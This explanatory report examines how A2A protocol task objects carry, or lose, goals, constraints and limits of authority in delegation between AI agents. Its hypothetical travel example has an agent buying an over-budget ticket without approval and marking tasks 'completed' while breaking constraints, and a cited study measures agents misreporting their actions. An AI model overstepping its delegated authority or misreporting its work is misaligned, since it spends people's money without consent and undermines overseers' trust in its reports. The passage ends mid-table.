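# Task objects in agent-to-agent protocols: how well structured fields carry goals and constraints

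## What an objective contains and what a task object is

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol through which one AI agent can pass work to another, including an agent that a different company built and runs. The protocol records each piece of delegated work as a task object, a structured record with an identifier, a current state, a history of messages and any outputs the work produces. Ordinary software can use this record to check whether a job is waiting, running or finished. But the person behind the request wants a particular result within particular limits, and the record can track the job's progress accurately even when it no longer includes those limits.

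### Agents and delegation

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when developers let it act on what it writes. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool here is software that the model can call, such as a web search or an airline's booking system. The model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call, until the work seems done.

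An agent can also hand part of the work to another agent. The delegating agent ("client" in A2A's documents) asks for the work, and the receiving agent ("server" or "remote agent") does it. The handoff is what passes between them so that the work can continue.

A handoff can fail even when every agent follows its instructions. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent splits a question among several subagents, and the developers at first let it give instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the automotive chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The instruction didn't specify a period or how to divide the work. Anthropic then had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. This is a company's account of its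 own product, without a controlled comparison, but the failure is familiar from one-line briefs to human contractors.

Delegation involves more than splitting up work. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define it to include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, along with clear boundaries and "clarity of intent". They also worry that in a long chain, an agent that complies with any request that doesn't trigger a safety filter will pass on a slightly mistaken request without asking what the requester meant, and the next agent may do the same.

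### Protocols, schemas and typed fields

A protocol is an agreed set of rules for exchanging messages. It specifies what a message looks like, which replies are possible and what each side does when something fails. Two programs that follow the same protocol can work together even if their developers have never spoken.

A protocol usually includes a schema, a formal description of the shape a message may take. The schema lists the message's typed fields, which are named slots that each hold a set kind of value, and marks the required ones. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, the reference page for the A2A task, a task's state must be one of nine listed values, and the time at which an agent recorded that state must follow a standard date format. A program can therefore reject "nearly there" as a state. But the text of a message may be any string of characters, so a program can confirm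 that text is present and learn almost nothing else from the type.

Identifiers, states and timestamps are tracking fields, which identify the work and record its progress. The substance is in content parts, the pieces of a message or an output that hold text, files, links or structured data. An output that the receiving agent attaches to the task is called an artifact. Google Cloud calls the task the "core unit of action" in A2A, and Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, in its early version 0.2.1, described the task as covering the whole interaction about "a specific goal or request". The request itself is in the content parts of messages.

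The first design principle in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) is that agents should collaborate "in their natural, unstructured modalities", even when they share no memory, tools or context. Google's designers wanted to avoid making the receiving agent into something closer to a tool, as a rigid form for every request would have done.

The receiving agent is also opaque by design. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the delegating agent sees a public description of the other agent, a task identifier and the states that the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This lets companies cooperate without opening their systems to each other, but the delegating agent cannot look inside the other agent to notice a misunderstanding early. If a limit is missing from the messages, the receiving agent has to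 ask about it, guess it or work without it.

### A2A's history and governance

Google announced A2A on April 9, 2025, with more than 50 technology partners, by Surapaneni and colleagues' count. On June 23 it transferred the specification, development kits and tooling to a new project under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) names Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as the other founding members. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026 (Ghumare dates the freeze to March 12), and it changed enough field names and rules that most guides from 2025 are now wrong in their details. On August 17, 2026, the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation,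 according to that foundation's announcement, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The Linux Foundation hosts the Agentic AI Foundation too, and Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes the move as one from the Linux Foundation's broader portfolio into its body for agentic AI. The Agentic AI Foundation also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, whereas A2A connects agents to one another.

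How widely companies use A2A is harder to establish, and the evidence here all comes from the project and its backers. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) claims more than 150 supporting organisations and production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations. A week later, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) put the number at "over 100 technology companies". The two figures may cover different things, and neither is a count of working deployments. The Agentic AI Foundation gives some specific cases, including Huawei's use of A2A between its phone assistant Celia and the agents inside apps.

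### The parts of an objective

An objective, in the broad sense, is everything the requester wants respected. A simple business trip can illustrate its parts.

An employee needs to rebook her trip because her meeting has moved. She must arrive before the meeting starts. A change of cabin or a fare increase of more than 200 dollars needs approval. The hotel may know her arrival time but not the reason for the trip. She tells her assistant agent all this, and the assistant delegates the rebooking to an agent run by a travel company.

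| Part of the objective | What it is | In the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result that the requester wants | A new booking that fits the moved meeting |
| Constraint | A condition that the work must satisfy whether or not it helps to reach the goal | The same cabin, unless someone approves a change; no word to the hotel about the reason for the trip |
| Preference | Something the requester would like but will give up if necessary | None stated |
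| Acceptance criterion | A test that decides whether a result counts as achieving the goal | Arrival before the meeting starts |
| Limit of authority | A boundary on what an agent may decide without asking | No fare rise above 200 dollars without approval |
| Purpose | The reason for which the requester wants the goal | Taking part in the meeting |

The request does not fit the labels neatly. The cabin rule is a constraint, but its exception depends on somebody's approval, so it also contains a limit of authority. The employee has not said who may approve the exception. She may have meant herself, her manager, or the company's travel desk. A person in the same office would probably know, but an agent at a travel company would not.

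An agent may trade away a preference but not a constraint. Tomašev and colleagues define constraints as the operational, ethical or legal boundaries within which an agent must carry out a task. If the employee had written that she would like the same cabin, the agent could have weighed that wish against a cheaper fare or a better arrival time. But she wrote it as a constraint, so the agent may not book that cabin until someone approves. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), an experimental study of handoffs, uses a message format with separate slots for requirements and preferences.

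The hotel rule limits how an agent may use a fact. The agent can know why the employee is travelling and still have to keep the reason out of a message to the hotel. A summary may keep the fact ("she is travelling for a meeting") and lose the rule ("do not tell the hotel"). *Facts Without Rules* (2026) studies this kind of loss and tests a typed handoff with separate fields for facts and for the markers that restrict their use. Although the rule is a small part of the request, it matters because a later correction cannot undo the disclosure. Tomašev and colleagues count sending an external email among the irreversible actions that call for stricter control.

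Arrival before the meeting seems the easiest part to test, because it only requires comparing two times, but the result depends on what counts as arriving. If landing counts, a flight that lands ten minutes before the start passes the test, even though the employee misses the opening of her meeting. Other requests have no such test. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks by how hard their outcome is to verify and by how subjective success is. Their example of a subjective task is "design a compelling logo", for which they expect a person to give feedback in several rounds.

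Limits of authority concern who decides. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of risks from AI, treats delegated authority as settling which decisions a system may make for a person or organisation, and it separates recommending an action from executing it. On the trip, the travel agent may find and propose a ticket that costs 340 dollars more, but it may not buy the ticket. A record that shows only that authority was delegated would miss this limit. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), which treats delegation as a security question, argues that the record must represent what someone authorised and under what conditions.

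The purpose is useful when the plan fails. Suppose that no flight on the day arrives in time. An agent that has only the goal and the test can report failure, but one that also knows the employee needs to take part in a meeting can suggest flying the evening before or ask whether she could join by video. However, the hotel must not learn the purpose, so if it is passed on to help one recipient, it has to be kept from another.

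### Structure, correctness and obedience

Structure alone does not make a handoff reliable, though developers often speak of "structured handoffs" as if it did. Reliability also depends on whether the content is correct and whether anything makes the receiving agent obey it.

Structure is the easiest to check, because a program can compare a message with its schema. A free-text handoff, written in ordinary prose with no required fields, has no schema to check against. It may still be entirely correct, for instance if the assistant forwards the employee's own words.

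Correctness depends on extraction, the step that turns a request in ordinary language into typed fields. For example, the assistant might read "a fare rise above 200 dollars needs approval" and write 200 into a field for the highest permitted fare. Because the field requires a number, the message passes schema validation, which may make the mistake look more credible. The travel agent then looks for a ticket that costs no more than 200 dollars in total, finds none and reports that the trip is impossible.

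Now suppose that the extraction went well, and the field for the highest permitted price rise holds 200. The only flight that arrives in time costs 340 dollars more. The travel agent gives great weight to arriving on time, so it buys the ticket. The handoff was structured and correct, but the limit failed because nothing checked the agent's decision before payment. A deterministic check, which gives the same verdict each time on the same input, could have stopped the purchase with a few lines of ordinary program code that compare the rise with the limit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that written restrictions in general are effective only when organisational procedures and technical controls enforce them. This is an argument rather than a measured result, but a number in a message seems unlikely to be an exception.

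Version 1.0 of A2A added cryptographic signatures to the descriptions that agents publish about themselves, so that a delegating agent can verify whom it is dealing with. But a travel company's agent with a genuine signature can misread a fare limit as easily as any other agent.

Researchers have begun to test the three questions separately. *Signed but Not Safe* compares, among other designs, an unchecked free-text summary, an unchecked structured handoff, and the same structured handoff with a second language model that can flag a violation and force one repair attempt. The first two designs differ only in structure, so comparing them isolates its effect. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested what happens to a binding stop as one agent passes it to the next. In some runs, the restriction weakened even though the shortened handoff had kept its schema.

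## Where the request goes in an A2A task

In version 1.0 of A2A, nearly all of the employee's request goes in the content parts of a message. The protocol also has typed fields for identifiers, senders, states and formats, but none for the arrival time, the fare limit or the rule about the hotel. A developer can still send each of these as a named value inside a part, but the protocol does not define those names, so their meaning depends on how the two agents interpret them.

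### From the Agent Card to the task

The delegating agent starts with the receiving agent's Agent Card, a file that describes the receiving agent and how to reach it. Ghumare explains that the card is normally at a fixed path on the receiving agent's web domain, but the delegating agent can also get it from a registry or from its own configuration. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the reference for the version 1.0 data definitions, requires the card to include a name, a description, a version, the addresses where the agent can be reached, its optional capabilities, its input and output formats, and a list of skills.

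A skill is a short entry about something the agent can do. It must have an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords, and it may include example requests. The travel company might list "Change a flight booking", with the keywords "flights" and "rebooking" and the example "Move my Tuesday flight to Monday". The entry has no typed field for inputs, so the company has to use the prose description to say that its agent needs a booking reference or understands a fare limit. Ghumare notes that because the protocol defines no semantics for skills, matching a job to an agent takes either a model's judgement or a routing table that developers build themselves.

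Listing a skill also came to promise less over time. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, which documents an older form of the protocol, clients "should have confidence" that an agent can reliably perform a skill it lists. In version 1.0, a skill is "largely a descriptive concept" covering behaviours the agent is likely to succeed at. The card can therefore help the assistant decide where to send the trip, but it doesn't commit the travel agent to any of the employee's limits.

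Next, the delegating agent sends a message with an identifier, a marker of who is sending it and at least one content part. For new work, it leaves out the task identifier because no task exists yet. It has no standard way to name the skill it wants, because neither the message nor the request around it has a field for a skill's identifier. The receiving agent has to work out which skill is wanted from the content.

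A2A Project's *Key Concepts in A2A* distinguishes the user, who starts with a request or goal, from the client agent that acts on the user's behalf. The sender field in a message does not make this distinction. It has only two meaningful roles, and one of them, `ROLE_USER`, covers everything sent from client to server, according to Google Cloud. The employee's exact words and her assistant's paraphrase would carry the same role, and no typed field records which of the two the travel agent has received.

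The receiving agent can then reply with a message, without creating a task object. Ghumare warns developers to treat such a reply as the complete answer. A message would be enough if the assistant had only asked whether the company handles rebookings. For longer work, the receiving agent creates a task and generates its identifier, which the delegating agent uses to ask about progress or add information.

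The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* includes an example in which the client's first message is only "Book me a flight". The receiving agent creates a task and asks where the traveller wants to fly from and to. The client answers "From San Francisco to New York" in a second message that carries the task's identifier. The task's goal is spread over the two messages and the agent's question, and no single field contains all of it.

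### What each field can hold

The table covers every field of the three objects that matter here, as Google Cloud lists them, in the spelling that JSON messages use. (JSON is a common text format for structured data.)

| Object | Field | Content | Tracking or objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | `id` | Identifier that the receiving agent generates | Tracks the work |
| Task | `contextId` | Identifier for a group of related tasks and messages | Tracks the work |
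| Task | `status` | Current state, with an optional message and time | Tracks the work; the message inside can ask or state something about the objective |
| Task | `artifacts` | Outputs of the task | Holds results, not the request |
| Task | `history` | Messages exchanged during the task | Can hold the objective, inside those messages |
| Task | `metadata` | Custom keys and values | Can hold parts of the objective, under keys that A2A doesn't define |
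| Message | `messageId` | Identifier that the sender creates | Tracks the work |
| Message | `contextId` | The group to which the message belongs | Tracks the work |
| Message | `taskId` | The task to which the message belongs | Tracks the work |
| Message | `role` | Whether the message comes from the client or the server | Tracks the work |
| Message | `parts` | One or more content parts | The main place for the objective |
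| Message | `metadata` | Custom keys and values | Can hold parts of the objective, as in Task |
| Message | `extensions` | Addresses that identify additions to the protocol | Names the additions in use; holds no objective itself |
| Message | `referenceTaskIds` | Identifiers of other relevant tasks | Tracks the work; an earlier task may contain part of the objective |
| Part | `text` | Any string of characters | Can hold any of it |
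| Part | `raw` | The bytes of a file | Can hold any of it |
| Part | `url` | The address of a file | Can point to any of it |
| Part | `data` | Any JSON value | Can hold any of it |
| Part | `metadata` | Custom keys and values | Can hold parts of the objective, as in Task |
| Part | `filename` | A name for the file | Labels the content |
| Part | `mediaType` | The format, such as plain text or PDF | Labels the content |

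Each part contains exactly one of `text`, `raw`, `url` and `data`. The sender's choice determines the form of the content but not its role in the job, so a fare limit and a thank-you note can both go into a text part.

Only two of Task's six fields, the identifier and the status, are mandatory. A valid task can therefore consist of an identifier and the state "working", with no description of the work. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* includes a similar example, a finished task that contains a weather report but not the question it answers.

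Even when the receiving agent keeps the messages, a program that fetches the task may not get them. Google Cloud describes a setting for how many recent messages to return. A value of zero requests no messages, and the server may always return fewer than requested. In a long exchange, the recent messages may all be about seat choices, while the fare limit is in the first message. According to an unversioned copy of Google's specification, the receiving agent decides which messages to store and need not store those that came before it created the task. A delegating agent that wants to compare the result with the original request should keep its own copy of the request.

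### Two timestamps and a list that Task does not have

Guides to version 1.0 are inconsistent about whether a task also contains creation and modification times. In its notes on fetching a task, *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* reports that the new version added these as `createdAt` and `lastModified`, and it includes sample code that computes a task's age from `createdAt`. But its list of changes to the Task object has only one entry, the removal of the old `kind` label. The release candidate shows both names in an example of how to write a timestamp, not in a definition of Task.

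Google Cloud's reference lists six fields for Task, none of which is a creation or modification time. The unversioned copy of Google's specification gives a single definition file authority over all data objects. The reference appears to come straight from that file, since its field descriptions still contain stray instructions to a program that checks the file's formatting. Two other pages, Google Cloud's REST reference and its older *Task* page, list the same six fields.

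*What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* describes the task as now including an extensions list "in messages and artifacts". The task contains messages and artifacts, which each have such a list, but it has no extensions list of its own.

The only standard time field in a task is the optional timestamp in its status. The assistant can use it to learn when the rebooking entered the "working" state, but not when the request arrived. If the employee wants an answer within two hours, the assistant has to record the starting time itself.

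### Looking for a field for the goal

No field in the table is reserved for a goal, constraint, deadline, budget or acceptance criterion. Such a field could instead be in the larger request that contains the message. According to Google Cloud, that request also contains a routing string, another set of custom metadata and a configuration object with four options.

The option `acceptedOutputModes` comes closest, because it puts a requirement on the result in a typed field with a defined meaning. It lists the formats that the delegating agent is prepared to accept, and the receiving agent "SHOULD" use the list to tailor its output. How binding the list is remains unclear, because "prepared to accept" sounds like a constraint, but "SHOULD", in the usual language of technical standards, permits an exception for a good reason. The field also covers only format, so the assistant can use it to ask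 for the itinerary as a PDF but not to require a flight that lands before the meeting.

A second option, `returnImmediately`, controls only whether the delegating agent's call waits for the work, and sets no deadline for it. By default, the call stays open until the task ends or the agent doing the work needs something from the delegating side. Ghumare calls this default sensible for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute research job, and he suspects it when calls time out. Such a timeout limits how long one connection stays open, so the travel agent can't use it to work out when the employee needs her ticket.

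The remaining two options set how many past messages the response includes and where the receiving agent should send progress updates. Both concern tracking.

The protocol's security fields govern the delegating agent's access to the receiving agent, not the limits of the receiving agent's authority. An Agent Card can require particular permissions from whoever calls the agent. Those permissions can establish that the assistant may use the travel company's service without settling whether the travel company's agent may spend another 340 dollars of the employee's money.

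According to Google Cloud, the command for listing tasks lets a program filter them by conversation, state and time of the last status, so an operator can list every task that is still running. There is no standard filter for tasks due today or tasks with a spending limit.

A developer can't repair this by adding a `deadline` field next to `parts`. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* recommends that implementations ignore fields they don't recognise so that old and new software can work together, and the deadline would probably disappear without an error. Additions belong in metadata or formal extensions.

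Apart from the output format, the standard leaves the objective to the message content, and the official examples put it there. Ghumare's sample request, "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls", contains both the goal and the constraint in one text part.

### The travel request in two forms

The assistant can send the employee's request as text. The booking reference, place and date here are invented.

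```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-101",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {
        "text": "Please rebook trip QX7R2. The traveller's meeting in Chicago now starts at 14:00 on 12 November 2026, and she must arrive before it starts. Get approval before changing the cabin or accepting a fare increase of more than 200 dollars. The hotel may know her arrival time but not the reason for the trip."
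      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Or it can turn the request into named values and send those as structured data:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-102",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {
        "mediaType": "application/json",
        "data": {
          "goal": "rebook_trip",
          "booking": "QX7R2",
          "purpose": "attend_meeting",
          "arriveBefore": "2026-11-12T14:00:00-06:00",
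          "approvalNeeded": {
            "cabinChange": true,
            "fareIncreaseAboveUsd": 200
          },
          "hotelMayKnow": ["arrival_time"],
          "hotelMustNotKnow": ["purpose"]
        }
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Both versions are valid, and A2A treats them almost identically. It requires each to have a message identifier, a role and at least one part. If the assistant left out the identifier, the receiving software should reject either version.

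In the second version, the assistant made up the `goal` key and all the other keys inside `data`, rather than taking them from the protocol. Google Cloud defines the content of `data` as arbitrary, so it can be an object, a list, a string, a number, a true-or-false value or an explicit null. The message would stay valid if the assistant misspelled `arriveBefore`, wrote "two hundred" instead of the number 200, left out the hotel rule, or replaced the whole request with the number 42.

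Version 1.0 is more permissive about data parts than the older form. In Google Cloud's reference for the older form, a data part had to contain a set of keys and values, so a bare number would have been invalid.

The label `application/json` also doesn't settle what the keys mean, because it identifies only the notation. The travel company's card can list JSON as a format its agent accepts, but it has no standard field for the keys that the agent understands. In the last line of the data, only a convention in the assistant's software connects the word "purpose" with the key `purpose` a few lines above. A receiving program that doesn't share the convention gets only a list containing one word.

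The result depends on how the travel company built its agent. A language model would probably guess the meaning of `arriveBefore` correctly from the English words it resembles, interpreting the structured version much as it would the text. A conventional booking program might look for a key called `latestArrival` and find nothing. It might then refuse the job or search for flights with no time limit, and A2A doesn't determine which.

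If the two companies have agreed on the keys beforehand, the second version has a clear advantage, because a deterministic check can read the limit directly from `fareIncreaseAboveUsd`, whereas with the text, something must first extract it from the sentence. That advantage depends on the agreement about the keys, which the base protocol doesn't supply.

The assistant could also put both versions into one message, since `parts` is a list. This would give a model the full wording and a program the numbers. But if the text had 200 dollars and the data had 300, no field in the message would specify which figure the travel agent should follow.

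### Why the designers left the content open

One reason is that the receiving agent is opaque. The delegating agent cannot see its tools, so it cannot fill in their parameters and can only describe what it wants. Ghumare considers this opacity the whole difference between A2A and MCP.

But hiding an agent's internals does not require leaving the content of a request open. An airline's website hides its internal systems and still has a form with boxes for the date and destination. The travel company could publish a similar form for its agent without revealing how the agent works. A2A cannot derive its fields from the receiver's tools because those tools are hidden, but it could still define a few general fields that every receiver would understand.

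Another reason is that requests vary in content. Google's early specification lists text, files and structured data as forms that agents should be able to agree on, and the unversioned copy of the specification adds audio, video and embedded pieces of user interface. A request to repair a machine may consist mainly of a photograph of the broken part, and a request to check the accounts may be a spreadsheet with a single sentence attached. A goal field that accepted only a string would have suited neither. But a goal field could have contained a list of content parts, so this counts against a narrow field more than against a labelled one.

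The strongest case for openness is that the protocol has to cover many kinds of work. Google Cloud's older reference gives "cooking", "customer support" and "billing" as sample keywords for skills. An agent that finds recipes has no use for a limit on fare increases. A standard with fields for every kind of work would never be finished, and each receiver would ignore most of them. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* therefore leaves features for particular kinds of work to extensions, so that developers can try them without changing the core. Similarly, Ghumare reports that work by Google Cloud and PayPal on authorising payments runs alongside A2A rather than inside it.

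Deadlines and budgets fit this reasoning less well, because they apply to nearly every kind of work, from recipes to travel. One argument for leaving such fields out is that agents could share a field without agreeing on what it requires of them. If A2A had a `deadline` field, the protocol would also have to specify whether a receiver may accept a job it cannot finish in time, whether it must stop at the deadline, and what it owes the delegating agent for a late result. Without those rules, the assistant could fill in the field correctly and still not know whether the travel agent would keep to the deadline.

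## What task states and artifacts say about the goal

After sending the request, the assistant tracks the rebooking through two fields of the task object, `status` and `artifacts`. The receiving agent fills in both, so whatever the assistant learns from them about the goal is the receiving agent's own report.

### The nine states

The table gives the meaning of each state according to Google Cloud, using Ghumare's groups. In messages, every state name starts with `TASK_STATE_`.

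| State | Meaning | Who decides on it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| `UNSPECIFIED` (no group) | The state is unknown or indeterminate | Nobody; the data format needs a default value | Not defined |
| `SUBMITTED` (active) | The task has arrived, with an acknowledgement | Receiving agent | Work, or an end without work |
| `WORKING` (active) | The agent is processing the task | Receiving agent | Any interrupted or terminal state |
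| `INPUT_REQUIRED` (interrupted) | The agent needs more user input to proceed | Receiving agent | More work, once the delegating agent answers |
| `AUTH_REQUIRED` (interrupted) | The agent needs authentication to proceed | Receiving agent | More work, once it has the credentials |
| `COMPLETED` (terminal) | The task "has finished successfully" | Receiving agent | Nothing |
| `FAILED` (terminal) | The task "has finished with an error" | Receiving agent | Nothing |
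| `CANCELED` (terminal) | A cancellation ended the task before completion | Usually the delegating agent asks and the receiving agent carries it out | Nothing |
| `REJECTED` (terminal) | The agent has decided not to perform the task, at the start or later | Receiving agent | Nothing |

Google Cloud defines the states but doesn't list the permitted transitions between them, so the last column combines its definitions with the rules about errors. The firmest rule is that a task cannot leave a terminal state. Ghumare explains that sending a message to a finished task, or trying to cancel it, produces an error.

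Toolkits are less consistent about which state a task enters after an interruption. In the toolkit guide *Task Lifecycle*, a task returns to "submitted" and rejoins the queue when the answer arrives. In the diagram from PraisonAI, another toolkit, it goes straight back to "working". An assistant that deals with several companies should accept either state.

Tasks can also skip stages. A2A Project's *Life of a Task* names the same interrupted and terminal states, and a newer copy describes agents that always reply with a task object. These agents answer even a simple question with a task that is already complete, so `COMPLETED` can follow a day of work or a one-line answer.

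The delegating agent can only answer questions, supply credentials or ask for a cancellation. `SUBMITTED` doesn't mean that the travel agent has understood or agreed to the fare limit, since an agent may acknowledge a task and reject it an hour later. `WORKING` covers both the search for flights and the payment. No standard state shows that the travel agent is about to buy, so the delegating agent can't use the state to step in before the purchase.

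Implementations can make the states even less clear. A2A messages can travel in several formats, and Ghumare notes that the specification requires these to be functionally equivalent. But Corti, a company whose agents support A2A, reports `REJECTED` and `AUTH_REQUIRED` unchanged in one format and converts both to `FAILED` in another, with an explanation in the status message. A client that checks only the state would treat a task waiting for a login as failed.

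### When the agent has to ask

The interrupted states let the two agents settle a gap or conflict in the objective before anyone spends money. *Life of a Task* calls the receiving agent the domain expert and therefore the one best placed to notice missing information. Its example is narrow. If an agent can't tell which earlier artifact the client wants changed, it should set the task to "input required" and ask.

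If the only flight that arrives in time costs 340 dollars more, the travel agent should set `INPUT_REQUIRED` and put the question in the status message.

The employee never said who may approve the fare, so the assistant has to find the right person. If it answers "approved" on its own initiative, its message has the same `ROLE_USER` label as one that passes on a real approval.

The fare question, which is a request for approval, fits better under `INPUT_REQUIRED` than `AUTH_REQUIRED`. Although "auth" could be short for authorization, Google Cloud's definition of `AUTH_REQUIRED` mentions only authentication, which means proving an identity, usually with a password or a digital token. Corti's agents enter the state when a connector to an outside tool needs a login. The travel agent might need it to get into the employee's airline account, but that access wouldn't give the agent authority to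 spend.

These definitions leave it to the agent's own software to detect that information is missing. A language model can fill the gap with a plausible guess, and then it no longer needs input "to proceed". If the travel agent assumes that the employee would pay 340 dollars to be on time, the task moves from `WORKING` to `COMPLETED`, just as it would if there had been nothing to ask. The assistant learns of the guess only if the agent mentions it or the result reveals it.

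Each question also pauses the task until somebody replies, and a travel agent that asked about every seat row would save the employee no time. The state definitions leave each developer free to choose when an agent should ask. The assistant can reduce the guesswork by stating in its request which decisions the agent must refer back to it.

The assistant should keep the answers as well as the original request. According to the unversioned copy of Google's specification, a client that loses its connection may miss status messages, and neither side should rely on messages to deliver critical information. The assistant can recover a pending question by fetching the task, since the current status includes the question. But the receiving agent may not have stored the reply "yes, up to 340 dollars", so if the two companies later disagree about the fare, the assistant's copy may be the only record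 of the approval.

### How artifacts are built, named and streamed

An artifact must have an identifier that is unique within the task and at least one content part, which has the same structure as a message part. Google Cloud lists its other fields (a name, a description, custom metadata and a list of extensions) as optional. No standard field connects the artifact to the request or records which acceptance criterion it meets. The receiving agent may name one artifact "Draft itinerary" and another "Confirmed ticket", but only the wording distinguishes the draft from the confirmed result.

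The copy of Google's specification recommends that agents return results as artifacts and keep messages for communication. This can separate a result from a warning about it. If the travel agent attaches the ticket as an artifact and writes "this exceeds your fare limit" in its last status message, a program that collects only artifacts will miss the warning.

An agent can send a long artifact in pieces. Each update has two true-or-false fields. `append` tells the client to add the new content to an earlier artifact with the same identifier, and `lastChunk` marks the artifact's final piece. Corti's *Task Lifecycle* describes how its agents send an answer in fragments and then replace them with one clean version. A single run may produce a narration of the agent's intermediate thinking and then the final answer as separate artifacts, each with its own last chunk, so a client that stopped reading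 at the first last chunk would mistake the narration for the answer.

Artifact names help a client follow revisions. In an example from *Life of a Task*, a client asks for a picture of a sailboat and then asks for the boat to be red. The second picture belongs to a new task and has a new identifier, but it keeps the name `sailboat_image.png`. The protocol leaves linking the two versions to the client. The guide's reason is that the client decides which result is acceptable.

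When a program lists tasks, Google Cloud leaves out their artifacts by default, so an operator could see that tasks were completed without seeing their outputs.

A client can specify the form of an output in some detail. In an example from the copy of Google's specification, a user asks for a list of his open IT tickets, and the request includes a schema for a list of entries in which the ticket number and description are strings. An empty list would pass that schema, as would a list of closed tickets or somebody else's tickets. The schema doesn't mark the two fields as required, so an entry with neither would also pass. The formats in `acceptedOutputModes` specify even less.

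### Two completed tasks

Suppose that the employee's old ticket cost 290 dollars. The travel agent finishes its work and returns this task (the details are again invented):

```json
{
  "id": "task-77",
  "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
  "artifacts": [
    {
      "artifactId": "ticket-1",
      "name": "Confirmed ticket",
      "parts": [
        {
          "data": {
            "booking": "QX7R2",
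            "arrives": "2026-11-12T14:25:00-06:00",
            "cabin": "economy",
            "fareUsd": 410
          }
        }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The ticket is valid, the cabin is the same and the fare has gone up by only 120 dollars. But the flight lands at 14:25, and the meeting starts at 14:00.

In the second case, the task looks the same except that the flight lands at 11:40 and costs 630 dollars. The employee will be on time, but the fare has gone up by 340 dollars and the travel agent bought the ticket without asking anyone.

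Someone who reads "completed" might take it to mean any of four things, and the two tickets differ on the last two.

| Claim | Does `COMPLETED` assert it? | Late ticket | Expensive ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has stopped work on the task | Yes | True | True |
| The agent has produced an output | No; the `artifacts` field is optional | True | True |
| The output meets the request | At most in the receiving agent's opinion | False | True |
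| The agent broke no constraint or limit of authority on the way | No | True | False |

The third row depends on the word "successfully" in Google Cloud's definition, which could mean that the requester got what she wanted or only that the software ran to the end without an error. The second meaning seems more likely, because the neighbouring state, `FAILED`, is for tasks that finish with an error. Ghumare's sample code is also consistent with it. The sample agent sets the task to "working", runs its model, attaches whatever text comes back and then sets "completed" with the message "Done!". It would set "completed" even if the text were "Sorry, I found no flights". A careful developer could add a test before the last step, which a sample for beginners would naturally leave out, but the client would see the same state with or without the test.

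`FAILED` also doesn't indicate what the agent did before the task failed. The travel agent may buy the ticket and then hit an error while producing the invoice. A client that treats `FAILED` as meaning nothing happened might book a second ticket.

The assistant can catch the late ticket from the artifact alone by comparing two times. The expensive ticket is harder to catch because the artifact contains the new fare but not the old one. The assistant needs the original booking to work out the increase, and it also has to know whether anyone approved it. If the employee had approved the 340 dollars, the purchase would have been proper, but the travel agent could have returned the same state and artifact. The approval would be in the messages, if anyone had kept them. A breach of the hotel rule would be even harder to find, because telling the hotel why she is travelling changes nothing on the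 ticket.

The protocol gives the assistant no formal way to accept or refuse either ticket. Google Cloud lists eleven operations, which cover sending messages; reading, listing, following and cancelling tasks; managing notifications; and fetching an extended Agent Card. None of them records whether the delegating agent accepts a result. The receiving agent can turn down work with `REJECTED`, but the delegating agent has no matching state for turning down the output. The assistant can refuse the late ticket in its own records and ask for another flight in a new task, but the old task stays "completed".

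Two agents can use `INPUT_REQUIRED` to create an acceptance step. The travel agent would present the flight with its arrival time and fare, then wait for approval before buying the ticket and completing the task. The assistant could then have stopped both purchases. The protocol allows this step but doesn't require it, so the assistant has to ask for it in the request, and the travel agent may not comply.

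### Finished tasks that broke the rules

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how often an agent reaches the right result in the wrong way, which the paper calls a corrupt success. The experiment used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. The agent has a written company policy and tools for changing bookings and orders. The benchmark decides success mainly from the final state of the database.

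They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task. GPT-5, acting as a judge, then read every transcript and answered six questions about it:

- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Did it do what it claimed to have done?
- Did it report data from its tools correctly?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

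The stricter score multiplies the benchmark's result by the six answers, each 0 or 1, so one violation turns a success into a failure.

| Domain and model | Success by the benchmark | Success with all six checks | Success in all four runs | All four runs, with all six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Retail, Kimi | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Retail, Mistral | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
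| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
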